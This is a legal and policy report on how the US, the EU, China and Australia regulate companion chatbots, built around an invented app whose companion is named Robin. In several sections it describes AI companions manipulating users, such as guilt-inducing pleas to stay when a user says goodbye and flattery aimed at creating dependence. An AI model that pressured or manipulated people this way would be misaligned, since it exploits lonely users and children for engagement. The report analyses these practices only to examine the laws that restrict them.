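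The duty to prevent replies that encourage suicide is more open to a free speech challenge because it restricts content. In 2014 Minnesota's Supreme Court struck down a ban on encouraging or advising suicide but let the state punish people who assist it. A chatbot law differs because it regulates a company's product and usually requires only a protocol or reasonable measures. Still, a state would find it easier to defend applying the duty to replies to a user who has shown signs of danger than to a novel or a discussion of philosophy.

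### Simulated affection toward minors

New York's ban on chatbots expressing emotions to minors applies based on what they write. If that output is speech, the ban probably faces strict scrutiny. In *Brown*, Justice Antonin Scalia accepted that states can protect children but said they have no "free-floating power" over which ideas children encounter, according to MediaPost's *Mississippi Can't Enforce Social Media Law Against Meta, YouTube And Others*.

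*Brown* also sets a demanding standard of proof. California had studies linking violent games to aggression, but the Court required proof that the games caused it. The research on companions has the same weakness. Fang and colleagues could not establish that heavy use is harmful, and De Freitas and colleagues tested manipulative farewells only on adults. The farewell experiments would help a state defend a narrow ban on guilt-inducing goodbyes but would do little to justify a ban on all praise or opinion.

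The state's best reply is that "I get lonely without you" is a false statement a company uses to keep a customer. The First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. This argument is strong against a paid companion that begs a child to stay, but weak against a story in which the child has asked Robin to play a lonely dragon.

A free speech challenge can also block a broad ban on harmful design. In December 2025 a federal judge blocked an Arkansas law against social media features that companies know can cause harms including suicide, eating disorders and addiction to the platform. The judge found that the law restricted too much protected speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025). Insurance Journal (2025) reported that NetChoice had also argued that companies could not work out which content would break the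 law. A provider could make the same argument about Connecticut's foreseeability rule or New York's undefined "flattery".

A closer precedent for California's time limits came on 27 February 2026, when a federal court in Virginia, building on *Moody*, blocked daily limits on minors' use of social media (DLA Piper, 2026). Virginia let parents change the limit, so giving parents the same option is not enough to save California's two-hour default.

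### Age checks

In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to verify users' ages. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny because minors have no right to see that material and the check burdens adults only incidentally. This reasoning fits Georgia's duty well because that duty concerns sexually explicit features. It fits New York's less easily because adults must prove their age before Robin may remember yesterday's meeting, and minors have a right to hear most of what Robin says.

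Lower courts disagree about how far the decision extends. In June 2026 a federal judge blocked Nebraska's age verification and parental consent rules for social media but left a dashboard for parents in place, according to MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026). The same month a federal appeals court ruled for Ohio on its law restricting minors' social media use. Masnick and Gellis, in *netchoice*, a collection of posts critical of such laws, see that ruling as a sign that age checks are spreading beyond adult sites.

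A win for NetChoice may not protect a small provider. When a judge blocked Mississippi's social media law, his order covered only eight named companies, and any other company would have had to raise its own defence. The Supreme Court then let Mississippi enforce the law while the case continued (Bloomberg Government, *NetChoice Sues Virginia Over Social-Media Age-Verification Law*, 2025). The example app's provider should therefore keep complying unless a court order clearly covers it.

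### Limits on AI therapy

*Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) creates a separate problem for state therapy laws. In that case, about Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors, the Supreme Court applied the First Amendment to a counsellor's conversations with clients. NetChoice (2026) cites the decision in its Minnesota case. A company could use it to argue that Illinois cannot ban a supportive conversation just by calling it therapy. Bans on false professional titles are safer from First Amendment challenges because they target misleading claims.

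### Why an executive order cannot displace state law

Under the Constitution, valid federal statutes and regulations override conflicting state law. A president's order to federal officials does so only if Congress has given the president that power.

President Trump's order of 11 December 2025, published by the Federal Register (2025), calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI. It tells officials to put pressure on states in several ways:

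1. The attorney general must create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
2. The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state laws.
3. States on that list may lose some federal broadband money, and agencies may attach conditions to other grants, including a promise not to enforce a law while the state receives the money.
4. The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws.
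5. The FTC must explain when its own statute preempts state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs".

A promise not to enforce a law would bind a state's officials but would not by itself stop users from suing under California's SB 243.

The attorney general set up a Justice Department task force on AI litigation on 9 January 2026. The department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026) lists arguments the task force may use against state rules, including preemption and interference with interstate commerce. The commerce argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld California's rules on pork from other states despite their effects outside California. A state can offer a similar defence of a companion law that protects users within its borders.

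JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* says that a state law remains in force until the government sues and a court grants an injunction. It also says the Commerce Department must first refer the law, but the order does not limit the task force to laws on the department's list. On 24 April 2026, before the list had appeared, the Justice Department joined a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Barnes & Thornburg explain that the department argued the law itself required discrimination and so violated the Equal Protection Clause. That argument has little bearing on laws that require a crisis protocol.

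#### The exception for child safety

The order's exception for child safety only prevents the president's advisers from proposing that Congress preempt otherwise lawful state child safety laws. It does not stop the task force from suing over such a law or the Commerce Department from listing one. It also does not protect duties that cover adults, such as New York's three-hour notice.

The political risk of attacking these laws may protect them better. Brian McGinnis, a lawyer at Barnes & Thornburg, predicted in the ABA Journal article *Just like a bad suitor, AI personalities can be dangerous* that the order "likely won't stop states from acting in the companion-chatbot area". Ten more states enacted companion chatbot laws in 2026.

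### What Congress could do

Congress can override state chatbot laws by statute, but earlier attempts to restrain state AI laws failed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. The administration followed its order with a National AI Legislative Framework in March 2026, which has no legal force unless Congress enacts it. The GUARD Act has passed only in committee.

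A federal act's effect on state rules would depend on its preemption clause. Congress could set a minimum and let states go further, or it could forbid any state rule on the same subject. A ban on state rules could remove New York's restrictions even if the federal act contained nothing similar. Providers preparing for the duties that begin in January 2027 should plan to comply with the state rules and check each bill's preemption clause as it moves through Congress.

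Existing federal statutes give a wellness provider little protection from state rules. Device law preempts some state requirements that differ from the FDA's, but a provider that stays outside device law cannot rely on that preemption. Section 230 also overrides inconsistent state laws, but it is a weak defense here, as in private lawsuits, because the provider's own software writes the replies.

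### The FTC's proposed statement on accuracy

On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI. The FTC argues that consumers reasonably expect AI software to aim for accuracy because companies market it as a source of the best available answer. In the FTC's view, a company that secretly steers answers towards another goal therefore misleads consumers and violates Section 5. According to the text quoted in PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026), this is true even if the company steers its system to obey a state law.

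The FTC concludes that such a state law is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Its main example is Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Sequeira (2026) points out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had already repealed the original version. But the proposal also criticises the replacement.

The FTC accepts that a company may avoid deception by clearly stating that its model has other aims, according to the passage in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). If a disclosure cures the deception, a company can usually obey both the state and the FTC. The two laws therefore do not necessarily conflict, which weakens the preemption argument.

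Critics also dispute the earlier steps. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) argues that the FTC misunderstands how companies build AI systems and what "accurate" means. Consumer lawyers argue in NCLC's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* that correcting a system's bias does not make it less accurate. In Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), Keith Fentonmiller calls steering a form of editing that *Brown* and *Moody* protect. He notes that in 2004 the FTC declined to challenge Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" because judging it would have meant evaluating the news. The critics' objection is strongest for contested political questions, but the FTC needs no new theory to act on a chatbot's false claim to be human.

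The FTC's reasoning mostly supports the states when applied to companions. A law that requires Robin to disclose that it is software, or bars it from saying it misses a child, makes its output more truthful. New York's memory rule is a harder case because, in the example of the child with a peanut allergy, it could make the chatbot's answer worse than the child expected. Even then, the provider could tell users that the chatbot forgets health information between sessions.

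The FTC took comments until 31 July, and no final version had been reported by early December 2026. Even a final statement would not bind courts. The law firm BCLP describes policy statements as normally the least binding form of agency guidance.

### Which duties are most exposed

The ratings below are inferences from these cases and documents. The table runs from the greatest free speech risk to the least.

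| Duty | Free speech risk | Preemption risk | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on simulated affection, praise or opinions toward minors | High | Low | It restricts content, and *Brown* demands proof of harm. The order's legislative exception covers child safety. |
| Time limits for minors | High | Low | A court blocked Virginia's limits on social media. The limits do not alter truthful answers. |
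| Age check before non-sexual features | Medium to high | Low | It burdens adults' access to lawful conversation, and courts disagree about similar laws. |
| Ban on AI therapy | Medium to high | Medium | *Chiles* protects some therapeutic talk. The ban covers adults and keeps products off the market. |
| Risk assessments, audits and public reports | Medium | Medium | They compel companies to speak, and the order singles out reporting duties for review. |
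| Preventing replies that encourage suicide | Medium | Low | It restricts content, but the state's interest is very strong. |
| Age check before sexual features | Low | Low | *Paxton* upheld a similar check. |
| Referral to a crisis line | Low | Low | The information is factual and may save a life. |
| AI disclosure | Low, but higher for frequent repetition | Low, but higher for adults than for minors | The notice is true and uncontroversial. A federal disclosure standard could replace it. |

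## The European Union: AI Act, medical device, privacy and consumer rules

The European Union has no law specifically for companion chatbots. The example app would have to comply with general rules on medical devices, AI, personal data, consumer contracts and defective products. Its provider could not avoid these rules by operating from the United States. The AI Act, for example, covers any company that places an AI system on the EU market.

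### When a chatbot is a medical device

The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) covers software that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring, treating or alleviating a disease. As under the FDA's test, purpose matters more than form. *Reaching the last mile?* (Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a flat wooden stick, which is a food accessory in an ice lolly and a medical device when its maker sells it for holding down a patient's tongue.

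Under the MDR's preamble, software for lifestyle and well-being is not a medical device. The example app's offer of nightly chats for stress and loneliness fits that description. But the EU has no equivalent of the FDA's policy on claims that link a healthy habit to a disease, and it treats alleviating a disease as a medical purpose. The line "may help you live well with anxiety" is therefore riskier in Europe than in the United States, where it is probably acceptable.

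Marsfeldt and colleagues studied how the design of a chatbot for people recovering from a stroke affects its regulatory status. Two design researchers identified ten decisions a developer must make, and four legal scholars reviewed the analysis over three rounds until the group agreed. The result is informed opinion rather than a ruling, and a regulator might assess a chatbot for depression differently from one for stroke.

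The study distinguishes four roles. An assistant passes on existing information, an educator explains it, a coach encourages healthy behaviour, and a clinical expert applies medical knowledge to the user's own case. The more authority a chatbot exercises, the more likely it is to be a medical device, and whether it is one depends on its most medically serious intended role. A friendly personality generally makes no difference unless it signals clinical authority, so Robin's warmth would not by itself bring the app under the MDR.

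The table applies this reasoning to invented versions of the example app.

| What Robin does | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests a daily walk to anyone who feels stressed | Not a device | This is general well-being advice. |
| Suggests the same walk as support for people with depression | Probably a device | The provider aims the advice at a disease. |
| Explains what depression is | Not a device | General education does not guide treatment. |
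| Reminds a user to take her antidepressants because it knows her diagnosis | Probably a device | Robin applies medical knowledge to her condition. |
| Assesses a user's symptoms and recommends what to do about them | Device, Class IIa or higher | Robin performs a kind of triage. |
| Offers only general information, but as part of a clinic's follow-up care | Probably a device | The clinical setting suggests a medical purpose. |

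Marsfeldt and colleagues argue that occasional odd replies do not change a chatbot's status, but repeated departures from its stated purpose may lead a regulator to reassess it. They also suggest that a chatbot marketed as an "AI doctor" may still count as an educator if it only gives general information. Providers should not rely on this, because the MDR's definition of intended purpose expressly includes promotional material.

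The study's reasoning complicates crisis protocols. Encouraging a user to see a clinician is not a medical purpose on its own, so linking to a crisis line should not make a chatbot a medical device. A system that scores each user's suicide risk and recommends a response based on the score looks more like triage. The provider could argue that the system is a safety feature of a wellness product, but would be wise to get legal advice before launching it in Europe.

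#### Device classes and high-risk AI

If software counts as a medical device, Rule 11 of the MDR usually decides its class. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in Class IIa. The class rises to IIb if those decisions could seriously worsen someone's health, and to III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that neither informs such decisions nor monitors the body is in Class I, and its manufacturer can certify it without outside review. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed revising Rule 11, so a provider should check the current wording before choosing a class.

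A version of Robin that treated depression could be hard to classify. An official might argue for a high risk class because a missed suicide risk can be fatal. The provider might reply that Robin only delivers exercises and gives no information for treatment decisions, but that argument is weak if Robin chooses the exercises based on the user's symptoms.

Manufacturers of devices in Class IIa or higher need clinical evidence, a quality management system and a review by a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses products. Marsfeldt and colleagues knew of no purely generative model that had passed this process. They describe Prof. Valmed, which retrieves its answers from a controlled database, as the first chatbot certified in Class IIb for supporting diagnosis and treatment.

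An AI system that needs outside review because it is a Class IIa or higher device is also automatically "high-risk" under the AI Act. Its provider must manage risks, keep technical records and logs, ensure accuracy and security, and allow human oversight. A Class I device does not become high-risk in this way. As currently advertised, the example app is probably not a device, so it avoids both the medical device duties and the AI Act's high-risk duties.

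### The AI Act after the Digital Omnibus

In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The regulation did not change the start date of the AI disclosure duty.

| Rule | Start date |
|---|---|
| Bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerability | 2 February 2025 |
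| AI disclosure, and notice of emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Bans on AI that produces non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties for uses listed in Annex III, including emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 |
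| High-risk duties for medical devices and other regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

A high-risk system that reaches the market before the start date for its high-risk duties is generally exempt from them until its design changes significantly. This gives providers a reason to launch early. The exemption matters less for a chatbot whose provider often replaces the language model, since a new model could well count as a significant change.

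The new bans on sexual images are relevant to companions that can generate pictures. The bans apply even when the provider did not intend such images, if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them and the provider lacks adequate safeguards.

### The bans on manipulation and exploiting vulnerability

Article 5 of the Act bans a manipulative AI system if four things are true:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
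2. The aim or effect is to distort a person's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. The person therefore takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It requires material distortion of behaviour and actual or likely significant harm, but does not require a manipulative technique.

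The Commission published guidelines on both bans in February 2025. They are not binding, and *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, stresses that each case needs its own assessment. Some of the guidelines' examples resemble companion and wellness chatbots. One is a chatbot that impersonates a user's friend, according to DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025). Another is a therapeutic chatbot that exploits the limited intellectual capacity of people with mental disabilities to sell them expensive medical products. The Commission does not consider the stress of quitting smoking significant harm, so that stress alone would not lead it to ban a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit.

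The guidelines do not treat loneliness alone as a specific social situation, because anyone may experience it. A lonely adult would therefore usually have to rely on the ban on manipulation, while a lonely child could also rely on the protection based on age.

Suppose Robin replies to every goodbye with "Please stay, I get lonely without you." Experiments by De Freitas and colleagues suggest that such replies can change behaviour, which would help an official show that the second and third conditions are met. The fourth is much harder to meet. The official would need evidence linking Robin's replies to significant harm, which could include months of lost sleep or worsening depression, but not ten extra minutes of chat.

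The provider might call the reply lawful persuasion. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, an AI system is likely to stay within lawful persuasion if it is transparent, supports free and informed consent, and complies with other relevant laws. A chatbot that pretends to suffer when a paying user leaves would probably not meet the transparency condition. It could still avoid the Article 5 ban if nobody was likely to suffer serious harm, so the ban is better suited to extreme cases than to everyday pressure.

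### The AI disclosure

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are interacting with AI by the start of their first interaction. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list AI companions among the systems covered.

The guidelines are final but do not bind courts. The European Commission approved their content on 20 July 2026 and deferred formal adoption until the translations were ready. Its web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted and offers the translations.

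The Act excuses a provider if the use of AI would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and careful person. The European Commission limits this exception to cases that leave almost no doubt. A provider cannot rely on it if the chatbot is open to the public, including vulnerable people, and some users might not realise that it is AI. The exception is therefore much less useful to the example app than California's similar test for adults. An AI character in a single-player video game can qualify for the EU exception if it is obvious to every player that no human is involved.

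A single prominent notice is usually enough, but the Commission says periodic reminders are likely to be needed where users may become attached or dependent, for example with AI companions. It does not specify how often they should appear. New York's three-hour schedule would be a sensible starting point for the example app, although no EU authority has endorsed it.

The chatbot must also disclose that it is AI when a user asks what it is or seems confused about it. Hiding a notice in the terms and conditions is not enough, nor is calling Robin an "assistant" or stating that the app "uses LLMs". If children may use the chatbot, the notice must be easy for them to understand. Some of the example app's users are under 18 despite its adults-only policy, so the provider should write a notice they can understand.

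A separate part of Article 50 requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form, with some exceptions. A visible label on the chat does not replace this marking.

### Emotion recognition

The AI Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, so the term does not cover Robin inferring from a user's words that she is sad. If Robin analysed the sound of her voice or her facial expression, the definition would probably apply. The provider would then have to tell her that the system was operating.

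Emotion recognition is also high-risk, so the app would face the heavier duties from December 2027. heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms* reports that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 classify smartwatch software as high-risk if it detects feelings from data such as heart rate. Adding a mood-detection feature could therefore make an app high-risk, even if its provider never mentioned a disease.

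The AI Act's definition of emotion recognition does not follow the risk to the user very closely. A chatbot may infer more about a user's feelings from three months of confessions than another infers from the user's pulse, but only the one that uses the pulse performs emotion recognition under the Act.

### Fines and authorities

A company that breaches Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The limits for breaching the Article 5 bans are €35 million or 7%. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts. If the example app's provider were a small company with a turnover of €4 million, its maximum fine would be €120,000 for a missing AI disclosure and €280,000 for banned manipulation.

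National authorities would supervise the example app, because another company supplies its language model. The EU's AI Office has exclusive authority when the same company or group makes both the chatbot and the model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. There are exceptions, including for medical devices. A national authority that suspects a company under the AI Office's authority of a breach can ask the Office to act, and the Office must say within four months whether it will. Any user can also complain to the authorities.

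### Italy's action against Replika

The best-known European case against a companion provider relied on privacy law. On 2 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka, the American company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. It acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which lets an authority intervene urgently without proof that a user was harmed.

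The Garante was concerned about children and emotionally fragile people. Replika asked new users for a name, an email address and their gender, but did not check their age. Some of its replies were sexually inappropriate for children. Luka also could not rely on a contract as its legal ground for processing children's data, because children in Italy cannot validly enter such a contract.

In June 2023 the Garante suspended the block on conditions that included an age gate and a better privacy notice. Its investigation continued, and in April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million, announcing the decision the following month. The fine rested mainly on the position on the day of the original block:

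- **Legal basis.** Luka had not properly identified a lawful ground for each way it used personal data.
- **Transparency.** Its privacy notice did not adequately explain what it did with the data.
- **Children.** It had no age checks, although it claimed to exclude minors.

Luka had introduced age checks by 2025, but the Garante still found several weaknesses in them. It ordered the company to comply with the GDPR and opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained the model behind Replika. Luka could challenge the decision in an Italian court, or settle by complying and paying half the fine by the appeal deadline.

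The Garante did not have to decide whether Replika made its users dependent or lonely. This made the case easier to prove but limits what the decision can achieve. A companion with a clear privacy notice, a valid legal basis and good age checks could comply with these parts of the GDPR and still send messages pleading with users to stay.

#### What the example app needs under the GDPR

Many conversations with Robin reveal health information, and some may reveal information about a user's sex life or religion. The GDPR gives all of this information special protection, whether or not the company offers health care. Marsfeldt and colleagues consider explicit consent the most suitable legal basis for a commercial health chatbot, and often the only reliable one. It also makes sense for the example app. A user should be able to agree to Robin's memory without also agreeing to let the company use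 her conversations for advertising or training.

The provider should also assess the privacy risks before launch, delete conversations it no longer needs, and have a proper contract with its model supplier. Serious breaches of the GDPR can lead to fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### Unfair practices and the Digital Fairness Act

EU consumer law covers some conduct that Article 5 of the AI Act does not prohibit. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading statements and omissions, as well as aggressive practices such as undue influence. It does not require significant harm, but the authority has to show that the practice is likely to make an average consumer take a "transactional decision" that they would not otherwise take. If a company can foresee that a practice will particularly affect a vulnerable group, the authority applies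 this test to an average member of that group.

Buying a subscription is clearly a transactional decision. The Commission's 2021 guidance also includes decisions to continue using a service, such as scrolling through a feed. Under this reading, a chatbot message that makes users feel guilty for leaving could be unlawful simply because it keeps them in the chat. The guidance is not binding, so the provider could dispute this in court, but an official could make this argument much more easily than one under Article 5.

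The directive also bans some practices outright, including false claims that a product can cure an illness. Users harmed by an unfair practice can seek remedies such as compensation, a lower price or an end to the contract.

Before a user subscribes, the provider must explain the service's main characteristics. According to the European Commission, these may include the use of AI for a companion app, even if that use is obvious. Since June 2026, companies have also had to offer an online withdrawal function for contracts that consumers make online and have a right to cancel. The example app should therefore let a new subscriber withdraw without having to discuss it with Robin.

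The Commission wants to strengthen consumer protection with a Digital Fairness Act. It held a public consultation from July to October 2025 on problems including manipulative interfaces, addictive design, unfair personalisation and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. Its work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must then agree on a text, so the Act places no duties on providers yet.

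This law could be well suited to regulating emotional pressure, because it could ban a specific practice, such as discouraging users from leaving, without requiring proof of serious injury.

### Liability for defective software

A new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that users access online. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products placed on the market after that date, so the older rules may still govern an existing app until its provider substantially modifies it.

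Liability is strict, as it is for design defects in California. An injured user must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Compensable damage includes death, physical injury and "medically recognised damage to psychological health". A user could have a claim if Robin worsened her depression to the point that she needed treatment, but probably not if it left her lonelier or fonder of the app than she wished to be, unless a clinician diagnosed a resulting condition.

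The directive addresses two difficulties that the American plaintiffs face. Courts do not have to decide whether a chatbot is a product, and they can order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented a plausible case. If the company fails to disclose that evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect, causation or both once the claimant shows that they are likely.

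The provider may rebut these presumptions, for instance with evidence of another cause. But if the defect came from an update under the provider's control, it cannot escape liability merely because the defect appeared after launch. The supplier of a defective language model can also be liable as the maker of a component.

### Whether companions should be high-risk AI

Some people want the EU to class all AI companions as high-risk, whether or not they are medical devices. The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list in Annex III, but only within the eight areas the list already covers, such as education, employment and biometrics. Companionship is not one of them, so legislators would probably have to add a new area. They did not do so when they amended the Act in July 2026.

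In November 2025 the European Parliament pressed for stronger protection by calling for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions, social media and video platforms, with access from 13 if parents consent. The resolution is not binding, and an age limit would not protect adults.

The strongest reason for the high-risk label is that it requires providers to identify and reduce risks before launch. Article 5 and liability law depend heavily on evidence of harm, which usually appears after people have used a product for months. High-risk providers must also keep records and report serious incidents. Breaching these duties could help an injured user establish a defect under the Product Liability Directive.

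Knox and colleagues argue that current law struggles with harms specific to AI companionship. Their concerns include the lack of a natural end to the relationship, which can leave users feeling guilty about deleting an app, and the risk that users will lose their companion if the company shuts down the product. Neither necessarily involves deception, manipulation or misuse of data.

Opponents can reply that Europe already has many relevant rules and should enforce them first. Italy stopped Replika's data processing without a law on AI companions, and consumer authorities can already act against chatbots that manipulate users who try to say goodbye. The high-risk duties would be expensive for small companies, despite the Act's concessions to them. Regulators would also have to define which chatbots count as companions, a problem American states have faced, because people confide in ChatGPT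 as well as in Replika.

The high-risk label would also achieve less than it might seem to. Providers of most Annex III systems assess their own compliance, without a notified body. The high-risk rules contain no measure of emotional dependence, so a company could produce extensive documentation without testing how its chatbot responds to a user who wants to leave.

Existing law is adequate for false claims, careless use of intimate data and the worst manipulation, if authorities enforce it. Its main gap is that providers have no duty to test an ordinary companion for emotional pressure before selling it. A testing duty, perhaps in the Digital Fairness Act, would fill that gap at lower cost than the full high-risk regime. If providers could meet that duty with a few easy tests, the case for high-risk status and outside assessment would be much stronger.

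## Rules in China, Australia, the United Kingdom and Canada

Unlike the EU, China already requires companion chatbots to be assessed for safety before launch. Australia controls what companion chatbots may show children, and in November 2026 its parliament passed a much wider duty to prevent harm. The United Kingdom and Canada mostly apply laws written for other products.

### China

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published its draft rules, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)* (2025), on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January. It issued the final rules with four other government bodies on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. The law firm City-Yuwa translated the full final text into Japanese in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

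The draft covered any service that simulated a human personality and interacted emotionally with users. The final Measures cover such a service only if the emotional interaction is continuous. They exempt customer service, work assistants and educational tools that involve no such interaction. Robin is plainly covered because it remembers its users and offers them company every night.

It is less clear whether the Measures bind an American provider. Latham & Watkins considers this unlikely in *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), because the Measures, unlike China's general rules on generative AI, do not mention foreign providers. But app stores must check an app's safety assessment before listing it, so a foreign provider may have to comply anyway to reach Chinese users.

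#### Dependence and length of use

A provider may not flatter users excessively in a way that induces emotional dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships. It also may not make dependence, or the replacement of social contact, a goal of the service. The rule on goals is easier to enforce because a company's internal targets could show that it wanted people to depend on the app, while proving damage to relationships requires evidence about a user's life.

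If the provider notices signs of excessive dependence, it must show the user a prominent reminder that the replies come from AI. It must also remind users to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use, though adults may ignore this and continue. Latham & Watkins' summary links the two-hour reminder to users who show signs of dependence, but the article in City-Yuwa's translation applies it to everyone.

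The most useful rule for companions requires providers to stop the service promptly when a user asks to exit, whether by closing a window, speaking or typing a keyword. Providers may not continue the conversation to keep the user from leaving. The rule covers the manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues studied, and an official can enforce it from a transcript. The EU's ban on manipulation, by contrast, requires actual or likely significant harm.

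#### Crises and human takeover

Providers must require users to register and give information such as their age and a guardian or emergency contact. If a user shows extreme distress, the chatbot must produce calming replies and encourage them to seek help. If a user clearly shows that their life is in danger, or faces a major financial loss, the provider must intervene and promptly notify the guardian or emergency contact.

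According to press reports, the December draft required a human to take over the conversation when a user threatened suicide. The final Measures do not expressly require this. They call for "necessary measures", including suitable assistance, and for staff suited to the service's size and users.

False alarms are more serious in China than under American law because Chinese rules require providers to notify someone. The sensitive setting in the earlier invented example produced 998 false alarms in a month. In New York, each would give a user a hotline number she didn't need, while in China, a provider that acted on the software alone could send her mother an alarming message each time. The word "clearly" in the Chinese rules gives providers some room to have a person review the conversation first, and skipping that review would be unwise.

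#### Minors and older people

Providers may not offer minors virtual relatives, partners or other intimate relationships. Children under 14 need a parent's consent for any other service the Measures cover. Every provider must identify minors effectively and switch them to a minor mode with time limits and reminders of reality. Parents must be able to receive safety alerts, see a summary of use, block particular characters and restrict spending.

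The ban names virtual relatives and partners but not virtual friends. The example app's provider could argue that Robin may therefore befriend a 15-year-old in minor mode. An official could answer that relatives and partners are only examples of the intimate relationships the ban covers. The provider's argument would fail if the app called Robin a "big sister", because a sister is a relative.

The rules for older people are much lighter. Providers must guide them towards healthy use, display the risks prominently and respond promptly to their questions and requests for help. The Measures also encourage companies to develop companionship services for older people, who are allowed to have virtual partners, which are prohibited for teenagers.

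董 and 汪 (2026) argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that the Measures identify vulnerable users too simply, and propose considering mental state. Their criticism is sound in the case of a 35-year-old with severe depression, who gets no special protection until she shows signs of distress or dependence. But their proposal would require providers to find out which users are ill, and such screening could suggest that the service has a medical purpose. Services that involve health care must already follow the health authorities' rules in addition to the Measures.

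#### Assessment and penalties

In China, providers must send a safety assessment to the provincial internet regulator before launch, when they add related features, and when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 active users a month. The assessment covers how they handle emergencies, how long people use the service and how they protect minors and older people. The Measures set no test for dependence, so a provider could report average session times without learning whether anyone had become dependent on the app.

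Where no other law sets a penalty, fines range from 10,000 to 200,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $30,000), with the highest reserved for violations that harm someone's life or health. These fines are small for a large company, so the main deterrent is the authorities' power to stop registrations or close the service.

The Measures also forbid content that violates "core socialist values" or spreads rumours, so a user who confides in Robin about politics may get censored replies. Other countries could adopt the rule on leaving but not these content bans.

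### Australia

Australia's Age-Restricted Material Codes have applied to companion chatbots since 9 March 2026. Industry bodies drafted the codes, and the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, registered six of them on 9 September 2025. During the drafting, eSafety objected that the measures for companion chatbots did not cover companion functions within social media and other communication services. The social media code, eSafety's *Schedule 4 Social Media Services Core Features Online Safety Code* (2026), now treats an "AI companion chatbot feature" separately from the rest of the service. Some American bills would have exempted a chatbot for being part of a larger product.

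eSafety's *Age restricted Material Codes fact sheet* (2026) lists the content the codes cover: pornography, high-impact violence, and material that instructs people in self-harm, suicide or disordered eating. A provider can either prevent its chatbot from generating this material or use appropriate age assurance. The duty is therefore more flexible than MLex's *Australia introduces age checks for AI-companion chatbots, porn sites* (2026) suggests in reporting that Australians must prove their age to use companion chatbots. Providers must also supply crisis and mental health information. A company that disobeys a direction to comply faces a penalty of up to A$49.5 million.

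The example app could therefore avoid age checks under the codes if its tests showed that Robin reliably refuses sexual and other restricted conversations. The codes would not prohibit Robin from begging a child to stay in a conversation.

#### The notices and their results

On 16 October 2025 Australia's eSafety Commissioner sent legal notices to four companion providers, asking how they had protected children between July and September. Their answers, published in eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, showed that none of the four had robust age assurance. They relied on app store ratings or on the age users declared at sign-up.

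| Provider | Other findings for July to September 2025 | Change since the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Directed users to help when it detected self-harm material | Introduced age assurance and removed chat for under-18s |
| Chai | No referral to help; did not check outputs across all its models | Limited chat to paying subscribers |
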